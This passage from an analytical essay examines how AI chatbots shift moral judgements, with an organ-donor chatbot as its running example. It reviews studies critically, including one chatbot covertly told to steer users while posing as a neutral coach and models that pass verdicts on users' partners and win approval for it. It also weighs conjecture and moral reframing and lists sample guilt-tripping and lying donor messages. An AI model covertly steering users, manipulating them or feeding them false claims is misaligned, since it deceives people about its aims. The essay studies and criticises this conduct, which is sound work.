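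The paper also concludes that participants had internalised the chatbot's arguments and weren't just going along with it. This is hard to know because participants judged the same 20 dilemmas in every session and had discussed each one with the chatbot. Someone who remembered the answer they had settled on would score the same as someone whose principles had changed. Including a few new dilemmas in the last session would have distinguished the two.

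In the main article, Lyu and colleagues do not report what participants knew about the framework behind the chatbot they used. They warn of "covert moral engineering", the hidden shaping of users' moral beliefs through a system's design. They found that a built-in framework can shape moral judgements, but to show that it does so covertly, they would need evidence that participants neither knew about the framework nor recognised it from the replies.

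### From dilemmas to policies

In a second experiment, 274 people in the United States either discussed the dilemmas with one of the chatbots or judged them alone. They then read 11 policies that their local government was supposedly considering, and rated on seven-point scales how much they agreed with each and how likely they were to vote for it. The policies included compulsory organ donation after death, mandatory vaccination, the death penalty, a ban on most private gun ownership, and the torture of terrorists. The chatbots had not discussed any of these policies as political questions.

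Compared with people who judged the dilemmas alone, users of the deontological chatbot had a stronger deontological inclination (by 0.77 standard deviations) and a weaker utilitarian one (by 0.75). Users of the utilitarian chatbot had a stronger utilitarian inclination (by 0.67) and about the same deontological one.

Lyu and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much these changes affected the policy ratings. Each indirect effect is the amount the chatbot raised an inclination multiplied by how strongly that inclination was associated with higher or lower ratings. The deontological chatbot lowered agreement with ten of the policies, and willingness to vote for all 11, through its effect on deontological inclination. The indirect effect on agreement was −0.52 points for free choice on abortion, −0.44 for mandatory vaccination, −0.43 for compulsory organ donation and −0.31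 for torture. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant indirect effect on any policy's ratings through utilitarian inclination.

The policies that lost support do not share a political leaning. Lyu and colleagues explain this by *omission bias*, the tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. People who think in terms of rules may see voting for a new policy as an act that could break one, and keeping the old policy as safer. Utilitarians instead weigh the consequences, and because they expect different consequences from the same policy, they end up on both sides. This explanation is plausible, but every policy in the experiment was new, so the results cannot distinguish dislike of change from dislike of the policies themselves. A simple test would have been to ask some participants whether to repeal an existing law on compulsory donation.

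The evidence for this spillover is weaker than the evidence on dilemmas. An indirect effect does not show that the groups' average ratings differed, and the main article does not report whether users of the deontological chatbot rated the policies lower on average than people who had used no chatbot. Lyu and colleagues could randomly assign people's chatbots but not their moral inclinations, which may be related to other traits. For example, people with strong deontological inclinations may also be more religious, which could explain their dislike of some policies. Several of the 22 estimates for the deontological chatbot also have confidence intervals that barely exclude zero.

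If the spillover is real, a chatbot on the health service's website that reasoned strictly from rules, even about patient confidentiality, could make visitors less willing to support compulsory donation without ever mentioning it. The health service would not have chosen this effect and would probably not notice it. Voluntary registration might not be affected, since it requires no new law.

### A chatbot that hid its aim

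The chatbots in that research each argued from one framework with everybody. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot for which the side it argued depended on the listener. The 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong and 23 years old on average, read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly or a teacher hitting a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler. They rated how immoral each act was, from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved.

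After each rating, the participant spoke for five minutes with a chatbot that replied in text. For four of the scenarios, one chatbot discussed the act and tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. Its instructions described it as a neutral ethics coach and barred it from revealing which way it was steering. For the other four scenarios, another chatbot made small talk, such as asking whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. Participants then rated the act again, and 47 of them rated it a third time about two weeks later.

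| | Participants | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Pushed towards strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Small talk | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The row on strictness is smaller because many participants had no persuasion scenario that they had rated low enough for an upward push.

The ratings moved in the direction the chatbot pushed, and Teng and colleagues say the effect grew stronger over the two weeks. But the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, which is where extreme ratings tend to move by themselves. Suppose a participant usually thinks a judge who takes a friend's case deserves a 7, but gives him an 8 because she is in a bad mood. If she is asked again on another day, she will probably give a rating closer to 7 even without a chatbot. This is *regression to the mean*, and this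 design can't distinguish it from persuasion.

Teng and colleagues' overall measure of persuasion makes the problem worse. Drift towards the middle adds up in the persuasion scenarios, where the measure counts every move in the chatbot's direction as positive, but cancels out in the small-talk scenarios, where it counts rises as positive and falls as negative. The persuasive chatbot would therefore score higher even if it had persuaded nobody.

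The supplement gives a better comparison by matching the persuasion scenarios with small-talk scenarios that participants had also rated above or below 5. The small-talk ratings barely changed during the five minutes, while the persuasion ratings moved in both directions. This is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect. Some doubt remains because the persuasive chatbot made people think about the act again, while the small-talk chatbot distracted them with talk of pets. Further thought alone might have moderated some of the more extreme ratings. A chatbot that sometimes pushed high ratings higher would have resolved this doubt.

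The evidence for the two-week claim is weaker. Between the second and third ratings, the high ratings in the small-talk scenarios fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered barely changed. Teng and colleagues take this as proof that persuasion lasted, but it suggests almost the opposite, because ratings in scenarios that nobody had argued about were falling toward those the chatbot had lowered. They never compared the first and last ratings against matched scenarios, which would have shown how much of the effect was left.

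The effect also did not grow over the two weeks after the conversation. Teng and colleagues report effect sizes (Cohen's *d*, the average change divided by its standard deviation) of 0.74 to 1.58 just after the conversation and up to 2.27 two weeks later, but these don't fit their significance tests. With 26 participants, an effect of 1.58 would give a p-value far below the 0.001 they report. The figures they label *d* appear to be the standard deviations of the changes, because dividing the changes by them closely reproduces the reported p-values. If so, the true effects are about 0.5 to 0.8 just after the conversation and 0.5 to 0.65 two weeks later. Their tests also found no significant difference between the second and third ratings.

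Teng and colleagues also say that participants were unaware of the influence, because they rated the two chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing. But a person can notice that a chatbot is steering her and still like the chatbot, and it is unclear what "convincing" means for a chat about cats and dogs. Participants might well have missed the steering, since the chatbot had been instructed to hide it, but the study needed to ask them at the end what they thought the chatbot had been trying to do.

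The changes in how wrong participants thought an act was hardly carried over to how much punishment they thought it deserved. The conversation had a small overall effect on punishment immediately afterwards, but this had disappeared two weeks later. The push towards leniency never significantly reduced the punishment participants thought was deserved, so people can apparently come to see an act as less wrong without wanting it punished less.

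### Reversing a first answer

Persuasion can change a moral judgement even when people know about it. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026), participants knew that an AI was about to argue against them. The participants, 56 adults aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83, considered two well-known problems about a runaway trolley heading for five people. In the switch version, pulling a switch diverts the trolley so that it kills one person instead. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path.

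Participants rated the sacrifice from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate). The experimenter then reminded them of their answer and played a recording of ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, writing an argument for the opposite side. Participants read the argument aloud and rated the sacrifice again. A change from one half of the scale to the other counted as a reversal.

| | Younger adults | Older adults | All |
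|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed in the switch version | 23% | 39% | 32% |
| Reversed in the footbridge version | 32% | 41% | 37% |

Tamura and colleagues had expected fewer participants to reverse their judgement in the footbridge dilemma, because the thought of pushing someone to his death provokes strong feelings that arguments might not change. They found no significant difference. Before reading the argument, 73 per cent of participants had judged the push inappropriate, so most of them read an argument in favour of it.

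The difference between the age groups was not quite significant for reversals (p = 0.08), although older adults moved significantly further along the scale in the switch version. Age is hard to separate from familiarity with language models, as 84 per cent of the younger group had used one before, compared with 12 per cent of the older group. In the footbridge version, older adults who reversed had scored lower on nine of ten tests of cognitive ability. The researchers suggest that these participants may have relied on the AI's argument to save effort.

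People who had found a dilemma difficult were more likely to reverse their answer in both versions, as were people with little confidence in their answer to the switch version. General trust in AI and earlier experience with language models did not predict reversals. A deployer who wants to protect easily influenced listeners therefore cannot identify them by asking whether they trust machines. For example, people who are undecided about organ donation are probably more open to a chatbot's arguments than people who have made up their minds, whatever they think of chatbots.

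A third is a striking figure, but it is hard to know how much of it was due to AI. The study had no group that read the same arguments from a person, or that rated the dilemmas twice without an argument in between. A move from 3 to 4 counted as a reversal, and some people would make that move without being persuaded. An experimenter in the room also repeated each participant's answer and then presented the case against it, which may have suggested that the answer was wrong. The researchers told participants afterwards that the AI had not found their judgement incorrect.

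### When users ask for the verdict

The researchers in these experiments had a chatbot argue about morality, but in ordinary use people often raise moral questions themselves. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for examples in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. A smaller Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest.

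One measure researchers have used is "value judgment distortion potential", which is high when a user hands moral judgements over to the AI. Anthropic, where the lead researcher worked, published the rates.

| Level | Pattern in the conversation | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | The user sometimes asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | The user regularly asks for value judgements, and the AI becomes the arbiter of right and wrong | 1 in 210 |
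| Severe | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |

These shares are small, but a service with 100 million conversations a day and the same mix of users would have nearly half a million at the moderate level each day. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried the most risk. About 8 per cent of them were moderate or severe on at least one of the study's three measures, which also covered beliefs about reality and personal decisions.

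Sharma and colleagues grouped the 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe value judgment distortion potential by what the AI did. The AI most often judged someone's character, for instance by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". It also told users what to do, declared actions right or wrong, and said what people deserved. The judgements were mostly about people in the user's life, the user's own behaviour, or whether a relationship could work. Users asked questions such as "am I wrong?" in nearly all of these conversations, and they rarely disputed the answer.

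So the daughter who wants to refuse her father's organ donation may be a more typical case than the undecided visitor to the donor register. Nobody set up the chatbot to persuade her, but when she asks whether she is being selfish, its reply may settle the matter. Philosophers use the term *moral deference* for adopting a moral view because someone else holds it, and some see the risk of it as a reason for chatbots not to share their moral views.

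The word "distortion" is stronger than the data support. Sharma and colleagues measured whether a conversation could have replaced the user's values with the AI's, but they could not observe what the user's values were. They found signs of actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048 per cent of the conversations and of actions in 0.018 per cent, but none of value judgements. However, their method could detect distorted value judgements only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation, and someone who has adopted a chatbot's moral view has little reason to regret it. Some users may also have asked a sensible question and received a sensible answer, and the researchers accept that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself.

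The ratings are also approximate. The classifier came within one level of the human raters more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so a "mild" conversation rated "moderate" still counted as a match. The results are better evidence of what kinds of moral verdict people ask for than of exactly how often they ask.

Users seem to like these conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Training models on such ratings alone might reward them for giving verdicts. The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering ones.

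### Stances that nobody assigned

All the models in the experiments argued for stances they had been assigned. Lyu and colleagues' results therefore apply most directly when a deployer builds a framework into a chatbot, and less directly when a model holds a stance without being instructed to.

A held stance might well have a weaker effect than an instructed one. An ordinary model is often sycophantic, so it may confirm users' views more often than it changes them. It will also usually give several sides of a moral question unless told to take one. But a slight lean could add up over hundreds of conversations, and a single session cannot show this. Lyu and colleagues could have tested the immediate effect by adding a third chatbot with no moral instructions, measuring its leanings, and then checking whether its users moved towards them.

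The experiments also don't show how long moral persuasion lasts beyond two weeks. The effects on political attitudes that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had mostly faded within months. Changes in moral views might last longer because people connect these views with more of their other beliefs. They might also fade sooner, since few people regularly have to think about dilemmas like the trolley problem.

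Both experiments used GPT-4o, which is an old model by now. Lyu and colleagues registered their plans in October 2024, and Tamura and colleagues generated their arguments that autumn. Newer systems have out-argued champion debaters on policy questions, so it would be surprising if they were worse than GPT-4o at moral ones, but these experiments don't show how much better they are.

For anyone running a donor register, the largest gap in the evidence is that none of the experiments recorded whether participants later acted differently. They measured judgements about imaginary cases, opinions about punishment and intentions to vote on invented policies. A visitor could leave the chat convinced that people ought to register and still never fill in the form. The health service could measure the effect on registrations more directly by randomly assigning visitors to the balanced or declared version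 of its chatbot and counting the registrations from each.

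## Arguing from values the persuader does not hold

A health service wants people to register as organ donors because transplants save lives. Some visitors to its website care more about other things, such as deciding for themselves what happens to their bodies or following the rules of their religion. Its chatbot might be more persuasive if it argued from those visitors' values, even if neither the health service nor the model shares them. People faced the same choice long before chatbots, and political philosophers have set out conditions under which arguing this way is honest.

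### Reasoning from conjecture

In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), the philosopher John Rawls asked how citizens with very different religions and philosophies can justify laws to each other. He thought they should mostly use *public justification*, which starts from premises that the speaker accepts and thinks others could reasonably accept too. But they may also draw on a religion or philosophy that not everyone shares. In a *declaration*, speakers explain how their own beliefs lead them to support fair political institutions, without expecting anyone else to adopt those beliefs. In *reasoning from conjecture*, they argue from what they take to be the listener's beliefs and try to show that the listener can accept the conclusion after all.

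In Rawls's example, an atheist might tell a believer that God sets limits on our liberty, one of which is that we must leave other people free to worship as they choose. She can say this without claiming that God exists, because she is offering a reason for toleration that the believer himself could assert.

Rawls required conjecture to be sincere and not manipulative. Speakers must openly explain their intentions and say that they do not assert the premises they argue from. They should aim to clear up what they take to be a misunderstanding, which may be partly their own.

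Suppose a visitor tells the donor chatbot that her church forbids donation, when the church's published guidance allows it. To follow Rawls, the chatbot would have to say that it is there to argue for registration and is not speaking as a member of her church. It could then show her the guidance, which would be useful to her even if she still decided against registering. But if her church leaves the matter to each person's conscience, and hers tells her not to register, the chatbot has no misunderstanding to correct. If it kept looking for Bible verses in favour of donation, it would no longer be doing what Rawls described.

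Rawls also had a narrower purpose than recruiting organ donors. He wanted to show people that their beliefs allow them to support a constitutional democracy. All citizens must live under the same constitution, so there is a strong reason to look for a basis on which each can accept it. There is no comparable need for everyone to become an organ donor, so a health service that borrows Rawls's method needs its own justification for using it.

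Ferrara (2015), in *Political liberalism's legacy*, considers conjecture far more versatile than public reason in very diverse societies, because public reason depends on shared assumptions.

### Insincerity, cultural imperialism and authority

Rawls spent only a few sentences on conjecture. *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (Schwartzman, 2012) developed the idea and defended it against three objections: that it is insincere, that it is a form of cultural imperialism, and that outsiders lack the authority to interpret other people's convictions.

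Stevens and Clayton, in *Further Thoughts on Talking to the Unreasonable*, illustrate the worry about insincerity with a dilemma for any politician who discusses religion with people whose faith leads them to reject liberal democracy. Their example, as retold in Wong's *Conjecture and the Division of Justificatory Labour* (2018), has three citizens. Ian wants the law to enforce God's commands. Donald also believes in God's commands, but thinks they include freedom of faith. Richard supports democracy for secular reasons. Telling Ian that there are no divine commands alienates Donald, and telling him that he has misread them alienates Richard. The politician could avoid both problems by saying only what follows *if* one believes in divine commands. But Stevens and Clayton argue that he then looks disingenuous, because he is reading scripture only to reach a liberal conclusion.

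Wong replies that speakers can hold a prior view without being disingenuous, as long as they don't hide it. He asks them to disclose their beliefs and intentions and to be open to changing their minds, even about liberal democracy. His example is a speech that Bernie Sanders, a secular Jewish senator, gave in 2015 to about 12,000 people at Liberty University, an evangelical Christian institution. Sanders quoted the Bible to argue that Christians should find extreme inequality intolerable, and told the audience that he was no theologian. He changed few minds, but some students appreciated his sincerity.

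Stevens and Clayton accept Wong's conditions but point out that a sincere speaker can still seem insincere. Someone who says, "I think there are good reasons to reject your belief, but if I held it I would support democracy," is honest but may still sound dismissive. They would therefore leave most conjecture to people who share the listener's faith. This is a good point about what is likely to persuade, but it doesn't show that conjecture is dishonest, since a listener's unfounded suspicion doesn't make the speaker a liar.

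But the suspicion would be well founded for the donor chatbot. Its instructions fix its conclusion whatever the visitor tells it, so it cannot meet Wong's condition of open-mindedness. Stevens and Clayton agree that someone who isn't open to being wrong is not reasoning from conjecture. The chatbot could meet a weaker condition by staying open to correction about the visitor's faith and dropping the argument if she shows that it has misunderstood her beliefs. This would arguably satisfy Rawls, who asked speakers to be open about their intentions and to allow that the misunderstanding might be theirs.

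The charge of cultural imperialism is that powerful outsiders reinterpret a minority's tradition until it agrees with them. A chatbot makes this more worrying. One imam with an unusual reading of Islam may influence a single congregation, but a national health service could choose that reading because it favours registration, then have its chatbot give it to every Muslim who opens its website.

One answer is that religious traditions already contain much disagreement, and outsiders can report it without adding to it. Rawls cites the Muslim scholar Abdullahi Ahmed An-Na'im, who argues that Muhammad's earlier teachings in Mecca are the permanent message of Islam, and that the later ones from Medina suited seventh-century conditions. On this reading, Islamic law supports constitutional democracy and the equality of men and women. An-Na'im, himself a believer, presents it as the correct interpretation.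 A chatbot could limit itself to interpretations that scholars within a religion have defended, including those that oppose donation. It would be harder to accuse a health service of rewriting Islam if its chatbot also told people about Muslim scholars who disagree with it.

Stevens and Clayton note that some believers judge an argument by the speaker's authority. A Catholic who defers to the Pope on moral questions gives little weight to an outsider's argument, however good it is. Others hold that nobody can understand a religion without living it, or that one must read the Qur'an in Arabic. Stevens and Clayton report Schwartzman's suggestion that outsiders set out their scholarly credentials, but object that few politicians have any, because acquiring them takes years.

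A language model can quote the Qur'an in Arabic and compare schools of Islamic law in seconds, so the effort of learning a tradition is less of an obstacle than it was. But a fluent model may still misquote, and the people who most need an explanation are the least able to notice. The model has also never lived as a believer, which for some listeners is enough to disqualify it.

Schwartzman also replies that a view outsiders cannot understand is hardly a suitable basis for political power over them. This works against someone like Ian, who wants to put his religion into law, but not against a visitor who declines to donate, since she is deciding about her own body and forces nothing on anyone. She does not owe the health service an explanation it can understand. If she wants to discuss what her faith requires, the chatbot could put her in touch with a hospital chaplain of her own religion,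 much as Stevens and Clayton's division of labour would suggest.

### Moral reframing

*Moral reframing* means arguing for a position in terms of values the audience already holds. Researchers often use *moral foundations theory* to describe these values. According to this theory, associated mainly with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, people judge controversial issues by five basic moral concerns. The table shows how a chatbot might use each concern to argue for the donor register.

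| Foundation | Concern | Possible argument |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Kindness and avoiding harm | "You could save someone's life." |
| Fairness | Justice, rights and equality | "If you would accept an organ, it's only fair to offer yours." |
| Loyalty | Solidarity and self-sacrifice | "People in your own town are waiting for a transplant." |
| Authority | Respect for tradition and hierarchy | "Your doctors are asking you to register." |
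| Purity | The sacredness of religion and the human body | "Giving part of your body to save another is a sacred act." |

Of the five moral foundations, American liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, which researchers call the *individualizing* foundations. Conservatives draw more evenly on all five, with slightly more weight on loyalty, authority and purity, the *binding* foundations. In 2015 the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer reported that political arguments work better when they match the audience's morals.

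Someone reasoning from conjecture has to say that the premises aren't her own, but someone reframing an argument usually doesn't say whether she shares the values she appeals to. An appeal to loyalty reads the same whether or not its author cares about loyalty. Reframing also tends to rely on values typical of a group, whereas conjecture addresses beliefs that a particular listener is thought to hold.

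*The Moral Debater* (Alshomary, El Baff and colleagues, 2022) presents an early system that automated the process. The system extended Project Debater, IBM's debating program, and took a topic, a side and a set of moral foundations as input. It searched 400 million news articles for sentences on the topic. A classifier then labelled the foundations each sentence appealed to, and the system discarded any sentence that appealed to none or to one the user had not asked for. From the rest, it kept likely claims and evidence for the chosen side and arranged them into an argument with one paragraph per theme.

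The morals in a text are hard to label automatically. The researchers collected 230,000 short texts from Reddit, labelled them by matching the topics in each text to a moral lexicon, and trained the classifier on random samples of 50,000. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these labels, and only 44 were acceptable to both. The finished classifier scored 0.40 out of 1 on F1, a standard measure that penalises both missed and false labels. The older methods they tried scored lower.

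The researchers generated 60 arguments covering both sides of ten controversial topics. Each side had an individualizing argument, a binding one, and one whose morals they did not control. Only six people judged the arguments, three "solid liberals" and three "core conservatives" according to a political quiz, all experienced in writing or editing. The judges ranked the three arguments for each side by how effectively these challenged or strengthened their own view. In the table below, a rank of 1 is best. The first column of figures gives the total number of morals the researchers themselves counted in the arguments.

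| Type of argument | Share of morals that were care or fairness | Mean rank from liberals | Mean rank from conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualizing | 53% | 1.80 | 1.63 |
| Binding | 33% | 2.17 | 2.23 |
| Uncontrolled | 32% | 2.03 | 2.13 |

Both liberals and conservatives preferred the individualizing arguments, and the conservatives did so more strongly. This fits the theory for the liberals but not for the conservatives. Alshomary and colleagues add that when arguments challenged conservative readers' views, binding arguments did slightly better than uncontrolled ones, but the mean ranks were nearly identical (2.19 and 2.22).

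The first column suggests an explanation. In both the binding and the uncontrolled arguments, about two thirds of the morals were binding ones (loyalty, authority or purity). The news sentences already contained many appeals to authority, so asking for more made little difference. The experiment therefore could not show whether conservatives prefer arguments built on binding morals.

Alshomary and colleagues also conclude that conservatives were more susceptible to moral framing, but neither of the figures behind this conclusion is clearly different from chance. Conservatives put a morally framed argument first 75 per cent of the time, and liberals did so 63 per cent of the time. Two of every three arguments were morally framed, so random ranking would put one first 67 per cent of the time, and each side had only three judges. The researchers call their results preliminary. The judges also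 rated how effective the arguments seemed, which may not match how far the arguments would change anyone's mind.

Language models can now reframe an argument without a separate classifier or a store of news articles. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave models one of eight instructions in experiments on UK political issues. These included an instruction to use moral reframing, an instruction to use facts and evidence, and a basic instruction only to be as persuasive as possible. The basic instruction moved opinion by 8.34 points and the facts instruction by 10.60. Moral reframing moved opinion significantly less than the basic instruction.

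This is consistent with Feinberg and Willer, who compared arguments that matched the audience's morals with arguments that didn't. Hackenburg and colleagues instead compared reframing with a model free to use any kind of argument. A matched moral argument may well be more persuasive than a mismatched one but less persuasive than a page of statistics. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so instructing a model to focus on values instead of facts may make it less persuasive. Even in the Moral Debater study, the judges mostly said that what they learned from an argument affected their ranking more than whether it matched their views.

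Hackenburg and colleagues also tested personalization, for instance by giving the model the listener's starting opinion and reasons for it. This added 0.43 points on average. They did not measure listeners' moral values directly, so a system given those values might do better. On present evidence, though, a health service would gain more from providing good information about donation than from adapting its moral arguments to each visitor.

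### A formal model of audiences and values

Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist, published a formal account in 2003 of how one argument can convince some audiences and fail with others. His *value-based argumentation framework* consists of a set of arguments, a list of which arguments attack which, and the value that each argument promotes. Each audience ranks the values in its own order. Whether an attack succeeds depends on that ranking:

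*X* defeats *Y* for an audience if *X* attacks *Y* and the audience does not rank *Y*'s value above *X*'s.

An attack therefore always succeeds when both arguments promote the same value. An audience can accept a set of arguments if none of them defeats another and the set defeats every outside argument that defeats one of its members.

Take three arguments about the donor register:

- *A*: "Registering saves lives." (welfare)
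- *B*: "My body is mine to decide about." (autonomy)
- *C*: "Registering is your own decision and can be withdrawn." (autonomy)

*A* and *B* attack each other, and *C* attacks *B*.

| | Listener who ranks autonomy first | Listener who ranks welfare first |
|---|---|---|
| *A*'s attack on *B* | Fails | Succeeds |
| *B*'s attack on *A* | Succeeds | Fails |
| *C*'s attack on *B* | Succeeds | Succeeds |
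| Accepted without *C* | *B* | *A* |
| Accepted with *C* | *A* and *C* | *A* and *C* |

Without *C*, the listener who puts autonomy first rejects the argument about saving lives. With *C*, she accepts it, although she still thinks autonomy matters more than welfare. *C* defeats *B* even by her own ranking of values, and no other argument defeats *A*. Bench-Capon called an argument *subjectively acceptable* if at least one audience can accept it and *objectively acceptable* if every audience can. Adding *C* makes *A* objectively acceptable rather than only subjectively acceptable, so the chatbot would not need to find out which of the two values a visitor ranks higher.

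A visitor whose faith requires burial with the body intact raises another argument, *D*, which promotes faith and attacks *A*. If she ranks faith highest, *D* defeats *A*, and *C* cannot defend *A* because it does not attack *D*. The chatbot would need an argument such as *E*: "Your faith allows exceptions to its burial rules when a life is at stake." The health service can check *C*, a fact about the register, and assert it in its own name. But *E* interprets somebody else's religion, so offering it means reasoning from conjecture.

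The model does not represent whether an argument is true. In a country where relatives can overrule a registration, *C* would be seriously misleading, because the decision would not be fully the listener's own, but it would still defeat *B* in the diagram. The model also treats each argument as a single unit, although *B* consists of a principle and an unstated conclusion, perhaps "so I shouldn't register". *C* does not dispute the principle but denies that the conclusion follows. It would not answer a listener who objects to being pressed to decide at all.

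The model also does not record why anyone put *C* forward. A program could find *C* by searching a database for an argument that attacks *B* and promotes the listener's highest value. It would have chosen *C* purely for its effect, without any conviction about autonomy.

### Whether this is deception

Someone might object that the chatbot deceives the listener by choosing *C* this way. The objection can be set out in steps:

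1. Anyone who offers a reason gives the listener to understand that the reason carries weight with them too.
2. Autonomy carries no weight with the chatbot, which offers *C* only because the listener cares about autonomy.
3. So the chatbot gives her a false impression by offering *C*.
4. The people who deploy it know this, and do it to influence her decision.
5. Knowingly giving someone a false impression in order to influence her decision is deception.
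6. So offering *C* is deception.

The first premise is true of some sentences and false of others. "You can withdraw at any time" is useful information and doesn't mislead a listener who relies on it about the chatbot. But "Being in control of my own body matters to me too" breaks the sincerity condition and is absurd coming from something without a body. The same argument can therefore be honest or deceptive depending on how the chatbot words it.

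A persuader can still mislead people without saying anything false. Teng and colleagues instructed their "neutral" ethics coach to use questions and comparisons to raise points such as foreseeable harm and the duties of a person's role. A question asserts nothing, so it cannot be insincere in the way an assertion can. But participants who believed the coach was neutral would have been wrong about why it asked about harm and not about mitigating circumstances.

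The second premise does not distinguish between two ways of choosing a reason for its effect. A doctor who knows ten good reasons to stop smoking may mention playing football with one's children because this patient has children. She picked that reason for its effect, but she also thinks it is a good one. It would be worse if she had picked it without caring whether it was true. The health service might well care whether *C* is true, since a service that asks people to sign up voluntarily presumably cares about their choice. To find out, one could ask whether it would remove *C* from the chatbot if the law changed and relatives gained a veto.

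A speaker's motive can matter even when the argument is sound. *Motive Matters*, a paper on liberalism and insincerity, considers someone who opposes affirmative action only because he dislikes black people. Reasonable people can oppose the policy, but the paper denies that this person is engaging in public reasoning. An audience that knew his motive would want to check what he had left out. The health service has a far more respectable motive, but a visitor who knew it would also have reason to look for arguments against registering.

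The objection also assumes that a sincere speaker must share the values she appeals to, or at least believe the view she defends. Philosophers disagree about this even when it comes to their own work. Buckwalter, in *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, argues that researchers should believe certain claims they publish, because research benefits if they do. Barnett, in *Philosophy Without Belief*, worries that philosophers disagree so much that it may be irrational for any of them to believe their own controversial views. He suggests that they can still hold a view sincerely if they reach it by reasoning that sets this disagreement aside.

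Something similar might be possible for a chatbot. If the underlying model, without instructions, reliably judged that *C* is a good answer to *B*, it would be disposed to support that step of the argument, whether or not it ranked autonomy above welfare. A tester could check this. It would be a modest kind of sincerity, but it would rule out a chatbot that recommends an argument the same model would call bad if asked.

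### The devil's advocate, the barrister and the mediator

People argue from views they don't hold in several roles, and few of us think of them as liars. An open devil's advocate, for example, tells the group that she will argue against its plan. Nobody takes her objections as her own opinion, so the first premise of the deception argument is false in her case. She may also help the group, although the evidence that machines can do the same is weak. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) compared the moral language of groups whose AI teammates took a contrarian role, a supportive role or neither. Words about care made up 8.25 per cent of the language in the contrarian groups, 7.25 per cent in the supportive groups and 7.84 per cent in the control groups. The overall differences between the groups were not significant. The paper describes the result as a modestly broader moral framing,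 but care was already the most common concern in every group, so more of it hardly makes the framing broader.

A barrister's audience knows that she is an advocate. An opponent can point out what she left out, and a judge can stop her from misleading the jury. A health service's website has none of these safeguards. Many visitors will expect a public health body to inform them, so if its chatbot is an advocate, the chatbot has to tell them that.

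An interfaith mediator comes closest to what Rawls calls conjecture. Suppose she is helping a mosque and a church agree to share a burial ground. She shows each side how its own religion could support the agreement. Both sides know that she belongs to neither religion, and each can hear what she tells the other. If she met them separately and let each believe that she shared its faith, she would be deceiving both, even if she quoted every passage accurately.

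### A different reason for every listener

Suppose the donor chatbot gives each visitor a different moral reason for registering. One visitor hears about fairness, another about loyalty and a third about Christian duty. There is nothing wrong with people reaching the same conclusion for different reasons. An-Na'im wrote that Muslims may support a constitution on Islamic grounds and non-Muslims on their own, as long as all agree on its principles, and Rawls called this a perfect example of *overlapping consensus*.

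But Rawls also denied that one can justify a political institution by giving each person or group a separate reason. Citizens need a basis that they can all share. By this standard, the health service should have at least one public reason for its donor register campaign, such as the number of people who die waiting for a transplant. It can then discuss other reasons with individual visitors, whose decisions about their own organs need no public justification.

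A chatbot that tailors its reasons may also contradict itself. It might tell one visitor that her body belongs to her alone and the next that his body belongs partly to his community. At least one of these claims is false, and the chatbot's designers can know this. If the chatbot instead makes each argument conditional, as in "if you think your body belongs to you alone, then registering is a way of deciding what happens to it", both arguments can be true.

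Sanders gave his speech in front of cameras, so anyone who suspected him of talking differently to secular audiences could compare recordings. Conversations with a chatbot are private, so a visitor cannot know that other people are told something else. She may assume that the reason she was given is the one the health service cares about most.

Alshomary and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They wrote that a system should tell people when it uses what it knows about their morals, and that their long-term aim was to show both sides of a disagreement a wider range of arguments, covering the morals of each. The donor chatbot could do both by linking to a public page with every moral argument it is allowed to use and telling a visitor, "You said that deciding for yourself matters to you, so I've picked the argument about that. The others are here." The health service would probably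 lose few registrations by being this open, because moral reframing performed so poorly against plain instructions to persuade.

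## Which means of persuasion are manipulative

A chatbot can treat its listener badly without deceiving her. It might describe the waiting list for organs accurately but in a way that makes her feel guilty, or keep asking after she has said no. Most people would call this *manipulation*. Philosophers commonly use the word for influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and is open to moral objection. They disagree about what makes influence manipulative, so the same message can be manipulative on one account but not on another.

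### Four messages from a railway intercom

Guerini and colleagues wrote four messages that make good test cases. In their version of the footbridge dilemma, Alex is standing next to a very large man when a voice from an intercom urges her to push him into the path of the trolley. The table adds a rough equivalent of each message for the donor chatbot.

| Message | What Alex hears | What a donor chatbot might write |
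|---|---|---|
| Plain argument | The man will die, but his body will stop the trolley before it reaches five people. | "One donor can save several lives." |
| Appeal to pride | The same, and Alex will become a hero. | "One donor can save several lives. You'd be a hero." |
| Appeal to guilt | The same, and if Alex doesn't save the five, she will feel guilty for the rest of her life. | "One donor can save several lives. Could you live with yourself if you said no?" |
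| Lie | The man's weight will trigger an electronic system that stops the trolley, and the fall can't kill him. | "Registered donors go to the front of the queue if they ever need an organ." |

### Bypassing reason

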